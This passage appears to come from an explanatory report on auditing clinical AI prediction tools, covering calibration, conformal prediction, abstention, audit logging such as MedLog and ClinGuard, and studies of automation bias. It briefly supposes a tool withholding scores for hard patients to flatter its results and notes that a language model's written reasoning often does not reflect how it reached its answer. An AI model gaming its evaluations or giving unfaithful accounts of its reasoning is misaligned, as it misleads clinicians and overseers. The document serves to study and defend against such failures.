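Suppose the hospital looks back at 500 patients whose predicted risks from the invented tool averaged 24%, all of them above the 15% threshold. If the tool were well calibrated, about 120 of them would have deteriorated, but only 60 (12%) did. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, because the 95% interval around that 12% runs from about 9% to 15%. If the hospital had reviewed only 50 patients and 6 had deteriorated, the interval would run from about 5% to 24%, and the committee could conclude very little.

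To see what this does to the threshold, convert risks to odds, which are risk / (1 − risk). A risk of 24% has odds of 0.316 and a risk of 12% has odds of 0.136, so the real odds are 0.43 times the displayed ones. If the same factor applies to every patient, a displayed 15% is really

0.176 × 0.43 = 0.076, or a risk of about 7%

A committee that sets the alert threshold at 15% is in effect accepting up to 85 false alarms for every 15 true ones, or 5.7 to 1. If the real risk at that threshold is only 7%, the ratio is 13 to 1. The invented patient's own risk would be 12%, so with accurate numbers her nurse would have received no alert.

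*Net benefit* expresses this cost as a single figure. It gives credit for true alerts and deducts false ones at the exchange rate implied by the threshold:

net benefit = (true alerts / N) − (false alerts / N) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

For the 500 patients, the net benefit is 0.12 − 0.88 × (0.15 / 0.85) = −0.035. Sending no alerts would give a net benefit of zero, so by its own standard the hospital would have done better without alerts for these patients.

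The AUROC would not show the problem, because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, and multiplying everyone's odds by 0.43 does not change that order. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and recommends the AUROC together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome.

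A calibration plot starts from a table like the one below, which puts the 500 patients among 5,600 invented ones.

| Average displayed risk | Patients | Expected to deteriorate | Did deteriorate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,000 | 80 | 35 | 0.9% |
| 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 36 | 3.6% |
| 24% | 500 | 120 | 60 | 12% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 5,600 | 330 | 161 | 2.9% |

The plot shows the displayed risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. All four of these points lie below it, so the tool overstates risk at every level.

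A single summary number can hide this. The expected calibration error here is only 3 percentage points because it averages over all 5,600 patients. Most of them are at low risk, where displayed and observed rates can't differ much, so the patients who trigger alerts have little effect on the average.

The Brier score averages the squared difference between each predicted risk *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a patient who deteriorated and 0 for one who did not:

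Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the tool displayed a risk of exactly 24% for each of the 500 patients, the score would be (60 × 0.76² + 440 × 0.24²) / 500 = 0.120. Displaying 12% would lower it to 0.106. The difference is the square of the 12-point calibration error. The score could fall further only if the tool could distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

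*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models* recommends checking whether a measure is "proper", meaning that its expected value is best when the predictions are the correct probabilities. The Brier score is proper, so a developer can't expect to improve it by exaggerating the tool's predictions. But the score is hard to interpret alone. Across all 5,600 patients, the invented tool scores about 0.028, while a program that gave everyone a risk of zero, and so never raised an alert, would score 0.029.

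### Correcting the numbers

Logistic recalibration takes the log-odds the tool produces and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to recent local patients:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

Here *a* = −0.84 and *b* = 1 correct all four rows of the table. The invented patient's log-odds go from −1.15 to −1.99, which is a risk of 12%. If high predictions were too high and low predictions too low, a value of *b* below 1 would make both less extreme. Bakumenko and colleagues list this method as Platt scaling, along with isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps instead of a smooth curve. Isotonic regression can correct more irregular errors but needs more data.

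The committee then has to reconsider its threshold. If it keeps 15%, alerts will fall sharply. To get as many alerts as before, it would have to lower the threshold to about 7% and admit that it accepts about 13 false alarms for every true one among patients right at that cutoff.

Before recalibrating, the committee should also ask why the observed rate is low. Alerts can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted events. If 120 of the 500 patients would have deteriorated and prompt treatment prevented this in 60, the tool's predictions were accurate, and lowering its risks to 12% would stop alerts that had helped patients. In the invented table, however, patients with displayed risks of 2% and 8% also deteriorated at less than half the predicted rate, although most got no alerts, so alerts can't be the main explanation.

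Another possible cause is a shortage of intensive care beds, since the tool counts transfers to intensive care as deteriorations and a shortage reduces transfers. Recalibration would then lower the predicted risks, and staff might take the lower numbers to mean that patients are less sick.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, called calibration "the Achilles heel of predictive analytics". Heart surgeons have paid it more attention than most. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, the developers of one established US score periodically re-estimate it, and researchers have done many recalibration studies of the European score EuroSCORE II because they noticed that its calibration had drifted. In studies of machine-learning models across medicine, researchers omit calibration more often than any other performance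 measure.

### Noise and ignorance

Calibration is measured across groups of patients, so a well-calibrated tool can give two patients the same 24% risk even when the evidence for one estimate is much stronger than for the other.

One source of uncertainty is noise. Suppose that of every 100 patients whose records match the invented patient's, 24 deteriorate. More training data would make the 24% estimate more precise but would not show which patients will deteriorate. Only new information about the patient, such as a fresh lactate measurement, could reduce this uncertainty.

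Too little relevant training data is a different problem. Suppose a 24-year-old with a rare muscle disease also gets 24%, but the training data included only a handful of similar patients. The developer can check for this by training the model 20 times on different random samples of the data. If the 20 versions give estimates between 22% and 26% for the woman with pneumonia and between 5% and 60% for the young patient, the second estimate is mostly guesswork. This check can miss errors, because all 20 versions are trained on data from the same hospitals and can make the same mistake.

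### A guarantee that holds on average

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible outcomes and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, uses patients whom the developer kept out of the training data. For a guarantee of 90% with 99 such calibration patients, it works as follows:

1. Give each calibration patient an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the tool assigned to what actually happened. A patient with a risk of 24% scores 0.24 if she stayed stable and 0.76 if she deteriorated.
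2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. The general rule is to take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the number of calibration patients, α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose error score would be no higher than that cut-off.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th smallest calibration score, and whenever it is, the set contains the true outcome.

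Suppose the cut-off is 0.26. For the invented patient, "stays stable" scores 0.24 and "deteriorates" scores 0.76, so only "stays stable" is below the cut-off and goes in the set. The patient has just triggered an alert, yet the set leaves out deterioration and the method's guarantee still holds.

The guarantee is an average over all patients. Because few patients deteriorate, it can hold even when the sets are wrong for every patient who does. Suppose 94 of the 99 calibration patients stayed stable and 5 deteriorated, and none of those 5 had a displayed risk as high as 74%. The sets are then right for 90 of the stable patients and wrong for all 5 who deteriorated.

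A developer can avoid this result by calibrating on deteriorating patients alone. Suppose the 90th smallest score among 99 of them is 0.96. The tool may then rule out deterioration only for patients whose predicted risk is below 4%. On average, it will wrongly do so for at most one in ten patients who deteriorate. If 5% of patients deteriorate, the developer needs about 2,000 patients to find 99 who do.

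Even this guarantee is an average over patients. The rule could catch 95% of deteriorating patients with pneumonia and 60% of those with liver failure. No method can guarantee 90% for each individual without strong assumptions, because a patient's exact combination of measurements may never have occurred before. The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration patients, so with 99 calibration patients, the true coverage of a particular cut-off usually lies between 84% and 95%. If the ward's patients change after calibration, the counting argument no longer applies.

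### Withholding a score

A tool can also abstain, showing no risk score when its uncertainty passes a set limit. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest testing this before clinical use by plotting the error rate against the share of patients who still get a score. Clinicians would then help choose the limit.

In the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the tool made 90 errors: 70 false alarms and 20 missed deteriorations. Suppose it withholds its 100 least certain scores, and these include 35 of the errors. The error rate then falls from 9% for all patients to about 6% (55 in 900) for those who still get a score.

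That improvement could mislead a committee. If 20 of the 50 deteriorating patients are among the 100 without a score, staff have to find them without the tool's help. The committee needs to see outcomes for patients without scores too, or a vendor could improve its results by withholding scores for the patients who are hardest to predict.

When the tool has no reliable score, the screen should show this and direct staff to the ward's usual points system, because a blank space could look like a low risk. It should also show the reason if possible, so that the nurse knows whether another blood test might help.

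### When the data or the patients change

How a tool should handle a value missing from a record depends on why it is missing. If an analyser breaks down, lactate results go missing at random. If doctors order the test less often for younger patients, the gaps depend on age, which the tool has as an input. The hardest case is when a doctor skips the test because the patient seems well to them, since that impression may not be in the record.

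Developers can delete values and measure how performance changes, but random deletion imitates only the gaps left by a broken analyser. A better test would also delete lactate results mainly from the least ill patients, because doctors are less likely to measure lactate in them.

Fallback rules for missing data, like the intensive care mortality model's switch to vital signs alone, need care too. The invented patient's alert clears at 04:10 only because her lactate result has expired. A safer rule would keep the alert active and prompt the nurse for a new blood test.

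A tool that is well calibrated overall can also be wrong for particular groups. Suppose that 400 of the 500 patients were under 85 and 36 of them (9%) deteriorated, while 24 of the 100 older patients (24%) did. The original tool's estimate was right for the oldest patients, and recalibrating everyone to 12% would have halved their displayed risk and stopped their alerts. The invented tool's card lists its calibration over 85 as unknown, so the committee would have had a reason to check.

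*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examines whether the calibration of a tool used at the Mount Sinai health system in New York has changed for different groups of patients since its launch, and how well recalibration works. The paper notes that few earlier studies had assessed models after hospitals began using them.

Bakumenko and colleagues recommend testing a tool on data from later years and from another hospital before launch. These tests can show that the tool is fragile, but they can't predict a change that hasn't happened yet, such as the pandemic that disrupted the sepsis model at Michigan.

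After launch, a hospital can detect drift by comparing the expected number of deteriorations with the number observed. Suppose the invented tool gives 40 patients a month a risk of about 24%, so about 10 should deteriorate. If only 5 do, that could be chance. Over three months the expected number is 29, and a count of 14 would be very unlikely if the tool were still well calibrated. The committee's first quarterly review would probably catch an error of this size, provided someone had recorded every score and what happened to each patient.

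## Fourth view: every output must be reconstructable afterwards

A committee can compare predicted risks with what happened only if someone has recorded every score and every outcome. Supporters of the fourth view treat that record as the main requirement. To them, "auditable" means that an investigator can find out later what the tool computed for a particular patient, which data it used, and what staff did next. They can accept a model that nobody can understand, as long as every run is logged.

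Suppose the invented patient's nurse calls the resident, who promises to come within the hour. At 04:10 the lactate result expires, her risk falls from 24% to 10%, and the alert clears. The resident sees that the alert has gone and visits someone else first. At 09:00 staff move her to intensive care, and her family asks why nobody came sooner. The resident remembers that the alert cleared, and the vendor says the tool worked as designed. Without a record of the 04:10 run, nobody can show that the score fell because a blood result had expired. The committee can't find out how many other patients this has happened to, and the developer has no documented case to use in correcting the tool.

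If the patient had recovered, perhaps nobody would have asked. Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Some problems, such as worse performance in one group of patients, don't fit the usual channels for reporting injuries. A health system that notices them has no obvious way to tell others.

### What the access log leaves out

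Hospitals already log who opens each patient's record. According to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, these logs track the viewer, the action, the time and the patient record. Hospitals have historically used them to investigate security breaches. On the invented ward, the log would show that the nurse opened the chart at 03:12 and the resident at 04:14, but not the 24%, the inputs behind it or the fall to 10%.

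The gap is widest for the patients a tool misses. An access log records what people do, and a low risk score for someone who is about to deteriorate prompts nobody to do anything. In the invented group of 1,000 patients, the tool missed 20 of the 50 who deteriorated, and the access log would have an entry for one of those scores only if someone had looked at it.

The chart can't supply the missing information either, because staff keep changing it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a study of what doctors did after opening alerts, describes how hard it was to recover what the record had contained earlier. It also warns that some sites may delete their logs after a limited period. In *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research based on such logs, 22 articles noted that the logs miss work done outside the record. Another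 common complaint was that the logs lack the detail needed to follow complex work.

### One record for every run

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a protocol designed to fill this gap. MedLog is modelled on syslog, the standard that computer systems use to send event reports to a central log. Each run of a model, whether it produces a risk score or a paragraph of advice, creates one record with nine fields. The right-hand column below uses invented values to show what the record of the 03:10 score might contain.

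| Field | What it holds | The 03:10 score |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event number, server, time of the run, time the software fetched the inputs, version of MedLog | Event 58213; 14 October, 03:10:04; inputs fetched 03:10:02 |
| Model | Name and version, with links to the model card and a description of the training data | Ward deterioration tool 3.2; link to its card |
| User | The person or software that started the run | Scheduled job, every 15 minutes |
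| Target | The patient, or other subject, that the output concerns | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | The data the model received, or pointers to it | Age 71; breathing rate 24, taken 03:04; lactate 3.0 mmol/L, taken 04:00 the previous day; other vital signs, laboratory results and urine output |
| Artefacts | By-products of the calculation, such as uncertainty estimates and feature attributions (optional) | Range from 20 retrained versions: 22% to 26%; breathing rate +10 points, lactate +9, starting from 5% for a typical ward patient |
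| Outputs | What the software sent to people | Risk 24%, above the 15% threshold; alert sent to the nurse's screen |
| Outcomes | What staff did and what happened to the patient, added later | Vital signs repeated 03:18; resident called 03:24; moved to intensive care 09:00 |
| Feedback | Ratings or comments from users | Nurse marked the alert as useful |

The software builds the record in stages. When the run starts, it sends a first message containing everything from the header to the inputs. Later messages add the rest under the same event number, including outcomes, which may arrive days later. If the model crashes halfway through, the first message still exists, so an investigator can tell a failed run from one that never began.

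The user field is easy to misread because it identifies whoever or whatever started the run, which on the invented ward is a timer. The nurse is recorded only in the outcomes and feedback fields. Noori and colleagues allow a hospital to add access-log traces to the outcomes field, showing what staff opened after the tool produced its result. Without these traces, the hospital could prove that the software sent the alert to a screen, but not that anyone saw it.

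The inputs field matters most for reconstruction. When data are too large to copy, such as a scan, the protocol lets hospitals record a pointer to the data instead. The Bern pilot also used pointers to database cells for ordinary measurements, which meant few changes to the existing system. A pointer recovers the original input only if the database keeps the old value when someone corrects an entry. Churpek and colleagues found that scores recalculated from stored data differed from the live ones, so a log of pointers could lead an investigator to the wrong number.

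Noori and colleagues suggest that places with few resources start by recording only the header, the model and the outputs. On the invented ward, that log would show that version 3.2 produced 24% at 03:10 and 10% at 04:10, but it would omit the expired lactate, so nobody could explain the difference.

MedLog is still at an early stage. Version 0.0.1 of Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, a technical description for programmers, has a "metadata" field where Noori and colleagues have a header. Every record must state which version of the protocol it follows, and the team says that developers and hospitals still need to agree on common standards.

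### Four pilots

The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the team later revised it. By June 2026, when Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) announced the project, the protocol had been tested in four pilots.

| Place | What the tool does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts severe tetanus from a wearable pulse sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
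| San Diego | Answers questions about patient notes for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern tool, BEACON, is the most similar to the invented one. It uses boosted trees and recalculates each patient's risks every five minutes. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. The hospital reasoned that doctors were already at the bedside during that hour and stopped sending them those alarms. The log supports the complaint, but it doesn't show that the change was safe. More than half of the patients (112 of 212) later developed circulatory failure, so some of the silenced alarms were probably correct.

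The log also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside could have seen. Noori and colleagues grouped the tool's predictions for patients who developed circulatory failure within the next eight hours by the age of the last lactate result. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order lactate tests when they are worried, and the model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign of higher risk and an old one as a sign of lower risk. A doctor who saw the predicted risk fall could easily have concluded that the patient was improving.

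BEACON's developers tested for this problem before launch and found only a minor effect, but their test left out the times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the problem arises. This is good evidence for logging live runs, because researchers often clean their data in ways that aren't possible on a ward. Some of the fall may still have been reasonable, since patients whom doctors had not tested for a day may have looked less ill at that moment. But all of them were within eight hours of circulatory failure, so an average risk of 1% was badly wrong.

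The researchers also used the Bern log to compare groups. For circulatory failure, the tool's AUROC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or more. When the researchers tracked the gap between the sexes over 18-day periods, it briefly rose to 0.311 and triggered a statistical warning. They attribute the spike to small numbers, which is plausible because only 64 patients were women. A hospital that monitors many groups over short periods should expect such false alarms.

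In New York, the Mount Sinai health system logged predictions from an Epic model of missed appointments. The model ranked patients only modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.646. It predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%, a calibration gap of 26.8 percentage points. At other times of day it predicted too many missed appointments. Evening visits made up only 0.07% of the records, so an overall calibration figure would have hidden the problem. The log also included the department, which suggested a cause. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments but only 5.9% of the others, and the model's training data probably included few patients like these.

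Because every record had a date, the researchers could also match the predictions to weather reports. During heat waves, storms and floods, missed appointments rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points, and the AUROC fell by up to 0.084. One author works for Epic, but the results are unfavorable to the company's model.

In the Ho Chi Minh City pilot, the logged tool often kept raising alerts while patients were recovering from tetanus, perhaps because its training data contained few recordings from recovery. The software logged a prediction only when its probability passed 50%, so the log can't show which patients the tool missed. In San Diego, a language model answered each question seven times and took the majority answer. The seven answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% of the time when the question was whether a patient had an infection. This agreement doesn't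 measure accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer seven times.

None of the pilots compared a hospital that kept a log with one that didn't. They show that hospitals can run the protocol at very different scales and that people who study the records can find real faults, but not that patients do better as a result, or that a hospital without a research team would have noticed the same faults. The Bern pilot took place within a randomised trial, but that trial tests whether alerts help patients, not whether logging does.

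A log of inputs can sometimes reveal a problem before there are enough outcomes to check calibration. The Israeli health provider Clalit used its own system to monitor the inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 it noticed a shift in the results of one blood test and traced it to a new testing kit that laboratories had adopted that March. The effect on predictions was small: eighteen months after the change, about 1% of patients would have had a predicted risk off by more than one percentage point. The same shift in an input the model relied on more heavily could have caused serious errors.

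### Reading, re-running and judging

Suppose the invented hospital has kept a full log. An investigator can use it in three ways, and each needs more than the last.

The log shows a risk of 24% at 03:10 and 10% at 04:10, and an alert that cleared between them. The inputs included a lactate result at 03:10 but not at 04:10. This confirms the resident's memory. It also suggests that the missing lactate result caused the drop in risk, but the investigator can't be sure, because other inputs may have changed too.

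Re-running the model can show what caused the drop. The investigator loads version 3.2, enters the 04:10 inputs and gets 10%, which matches the log. Putting the old lactate result back gives 24%, so the expiry rule explains the whole drop. This test requires the exact model, the code that prepared the data, and the inputs themselves, so a log depends on version records like those Imanov and colleagues propose.

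Re-running works less well for language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. In San Diego, the seven answers were not all the same for about one in six combinations of patient and question. *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* argues that identical reruns are neither realistic nor especially useful, and that medicine should log the original output instead. That seems right for establishing what a doctor read. An investigator can still learn from running the model 100 times on the logged input, because an answer that appears 95 times points to a different fault from one that appears twice.

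To decide whether the resident acted reasonably, the investigator would need to know how ill the other patient was, what the nurse said on the phone, and whether anyone had told staff that a score can fall when a result expires. No model log contains this evidence, but a log does protect the resident from hindsight by recording what the screen showed at the time. Judging whether the expiry rule is sensible requires data on many patients. The committee could search the log for every alert that cleared when a lactate result expired and see how those patients fared.

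### Making changes to the log visible

An investigator also has to trust that nobody has edited the log, which a vendor or hospital might have reason to do after an injury. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to expose such changes. The system checks actions that a language model proposes when it helps to coordinate care, such as sending a patient's documents to a nursing home. It approves, returns, blocks or escalates each action and logs the result.

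The protection comes from linking the entries. Each entry includes a hash of its contents, and each new hash also covers the previous one:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose someone at the invented hospital changes the 04:10 risk from 10% to 24%, to suggest that the alert never cleared. The hash of that entry no longer matches its contents. If the person recalculates the hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry, so hiding the change means recalculating the hash of every later entry. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a computer checked a chain of 100,000 entries in 0.66 seconds, so a hospital could check its whole log every night.

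The same speed would let someone with full control of the system quickly rewrite the chain from 04:10 onwards. They could also delete its latest entries. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their log tamper-evident rather than unchangeable. They add a digital signature on each entry, storage that can't be overwritten and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. They also require the hospital to publish the latest hash periodically to a witness outside its control. If the invented hospital published one every midnight, comparing hashes would reveal a change made the following week, but not one made before midnight on the same day.

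None of this makes an entry true. If the software recorded the wrong breathing rate at 03:10, the chain would preserve the mistake perfectly.

So far the evidence for ClinGuard comes from laboratory tests by its developers, who have applied for a patent. They introduced five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy number or a step falsely reported as complete. The system caught 91.1% of 1,000 faulty cases built from synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 built from real but old hospital records. The developers derived the faults from the checks the system performs, so the results give little evidence of whether it would catch errors nobody anticipated. No investigator has yet used the log to examine a real incident.

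If ClinGuard can't write to its log, it blocks every action. That is sensible for sending documents, which can wait, but it would be dangerous on a ward, where it would block urgent deterioration alerts. Noori and colleagues say logging should instead run alongside the model and never delay a prediction or an alert.

### Rules that declare their evidence

A log can show which rule produced an alert, but not whether the rule should have used the information it did. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, address this problem in genetics, where laboratories search millions of variants in a patient's DNA for the few that might cause disease.

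They write the decision as an ordered list of tests. The software applies each test in turn, and the first one that matches decides the outcome. The invented tool's alert rule could take the same form:

1. If the patient is under 18, send no alert. Not true, so continue.
2. If the patient is receiving end-of-life care, send no alert. Not true, so continue.
3. If the predicted risk is at least 15%, send an alert. True at 24%, so stop here.

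Anyone can read this trace and see which line decided the case. In the example from Bouzinier and colleagues, a list of this kind reduced 5.6 million variants to 55. The trace for one of the 55 shows that the variant matched none of the first 13 tests and that the fourteenth selected it.

The new element is a label on each rule, called a meta-predicate, that specifies what kind of evidence the rule may use. Experts separately classify every variable by its purpose, its field of knowledge, its scale and how researchers obtained it. Before processing any patient's data, software compares each rule's label with the classifications of the variables it uses. In one example, a rule is labeled as using evidence from human genetics about a single variant, but it tests a score that describes a whole gene and comes from population data, so the software rejects it. The check works equally well on rules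 that an AI system has written, provided that the system can't edit the labels.

The check has a large loophole, because the software requires only one variable in the rule to match each declared label. A ward rule labelled "vital signs" that tested both breathing rate and type of insurance would therefore pass. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this deliberately, because real rules mix kinds of evidence and a stricter check would reject too many of them. They propose labels that forbid particular variables but have not built them. The classification also depends on people assigning labels carefully. In their own paper, they label one set of gene-frequency data "experimental" in one table and "statistical" in another.

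The method would also pass a rule that used the right evidence with a foolish threshold, say 1% instead of 15%. And it handles only yes-or-no rules, so it could apply to the three lines above but not to the model that produced the 24%. Checking those lines would still be useful, because hospitals often change alert rules themselves.

Advice from language models needs a different kind of trace because there is no list of rules to follow. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu, 2026) proposes that a model answer only from a curated library of guidelines and studies and cite a source for every claim. A tamper-evident log would keep the clinician's question, the documents the software retrieved and the model's reasoning steps. This goes further than the links in Duke's Scout, which lead to the patient's own record. An investigator could see, for example,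 that the model had relied on an outdated guideline or had never retrieved the right one.

Alu presents a design but has not built it. The log of retrieved documents is the most dependable part, because the software can record exactly what it fetched. The written reasoning steps are less dependable, because they often don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A citation can also point to a real guideline that doesn't support the claim, so someone still has to read the source.

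### Objections to keeping everything

A log of every run duplicates much of the patient's record, and thieves or curious staff could misuse it. Noori and colleagues recommend encrypting the log, limiting access by role, replacing names with other identifiers, and storing pointers instead of copied data. Pointers create the difficulty described above, so a hospital has to choose between exposing less data and being able to reconstruct more. One compromise is to copy the few dozen numbers that a risk model uses and keep only pointers to notes and scans. Vendors also worry that someone with enough logged inputs and outputs could build an imitation of their model.

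Logging risk scores takes little storage. A 500-bed hospital that ran the invented tool every 15 minutes would create 48,000 records a day. If each record took two kilobytes, a year of records would take about 35 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Language models need more storage because one request can involve many steps and long documents. Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital logging all its AI tools would produce between gigabytes and terabytes a day.

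They suggest saving space by keeping full detail during trials and after updates, and only a sample at other times. The choice of sample matters, because a hospital that keeps only the runs that led to alerts, as the Ho Chi Minh City pilot did, can calculate how many alerts were right but not how many patients the tool missed. A random sample of all runs avoids this problem. Even a complete log will omit staff's use of chatbots on their own phones.

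Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use the log to watch them. The entry for the 03:10 alert shows that the nurse took eight minutes to repeat the vital signs. A manager could use that to improve staffing or to discipline the nurse. The data can also be unfair. The software in Ho Chi Minh City counted an alert as "ignored" unless a clinician interacted with it on the screen, so a doctor who went straight to the bedside would count as having ignored it. Noori and colleagues want clinicians strongly represented on the bodies that govern the log, and they want hospitals to present it as a means of learning. A written rule against using the log for discipline would probably reassure staff more.

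Lawyers may want the log too. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, US malpractice cases already draw on the record system's hidden data, which can show whether a clinician saw an important note at once or hours later. Noori and colleagues suggest storing AI outputs in the patient's record and only pointers in the log, so that the log stays outside the legal medical record. That may not keep it out of court, since most users never see the hidden data in today's record systems and it is still used as evidence. In the invented case, the log would show that the nurse acted promptly and that the alert disappeared for a technical reason, which would help the staff and hurt the vendor. Hospitals may have less choice about keeping a log in future, because the EU's AI Act includes a duty to log for high-risk systems.

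People may also work to improve the logged numbers instead of the care itself. For example, a hospital could cut its recorded errors by narrowing what it logs. Noori and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to decide in advance how they will analyse the records and who will answer for the results.

The hardest objection is that alerts change the outcomes the log records. As with calibration, when staff prevent a deterioration, the alert looks like a false alarm, so the log can understate how often the tool was right.

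The bias can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. In Bern, staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the alarms caused the tests, because the doctors may have noticed the same decline on their own. But the Bern team's definition of circulatory failure includes a raised lactate. If alarms do lead to more tests, staff will also find failures that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and the tool's measured accuracy will rise.

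A complete log makes this problem easier to study, though it cannot remove it. Gallo and colleagues estimated the effect of Stanford's alerts by comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. A hospital could repeat that analysis with its own log if it had kept the scores of patients who triggered no alert.

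## Do explanations help clinicians notice a wrong prediction?

An investigator can use a log to find a wrong score after the event. Supporters of the first view want the nurse to catch it at 03:10, for example by recounting a breathing rate listed among the reasons. Supporters of the third view doubt that this happens often, because they expect clinicians to take a plausible list of reasons as a sign that the score is right.

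Researchers can test these expectations. If reasons help clinicians judge a prediction, they should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. If reasons only persuade, clinicians should follow both more often. Overall accuracy can't separate the two effects, as an invented example shows. A tool gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right. Without reasons, clinicians follow 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong. Rejecting wrong advice counts as a correct decision.

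| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Reasons that help clinicians judge | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Reasons that only persuade | 64 | 8 | 72 |

With persuasive reasons, clinicians make six more correct decisions even though they catch fewer errors, because the tool is usually right. If only 20 of the 100 pieces of advice were right, the same persuasion would reduce correct decisions from 54 to 48.

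Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

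### A deliberately biased model

In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from such errors. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was to be the cause.

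Participants saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. A random half of the participants also saw a heat map highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction.

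| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points to the biased model, and the heat map recovered about 2.3 of them (95% interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they did not reverse the full loss.

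The maps gave clinicians reason to doubt some predictions. For the model biased by age, they highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Michigan Engineering reproduces an X-ray of a patient without pneumonia on which the highlighted areas were outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Many may not have known what to look for, as Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants were unaware that a model could be systematically biased.

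This is strong evidence against heat maps but weaker evidence against the list on the invented ward. A clinician has to work out what a bright patch over a bone means, whereas "age over 80: +30 points" shows the fault in words. The researchers suggested that text might work better than images.

### Reasons written in words

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists did better when AI advice included written reasoning. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists received 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step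 reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis, although the 95% interval for the second difference (0.3 to 14.2) only just excludes zero.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. When it came with little or no explanation, they followed it 25.0% of the time if the accompanying text was accurate and 30.6% if it wasn't. These figures don't show that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it did.

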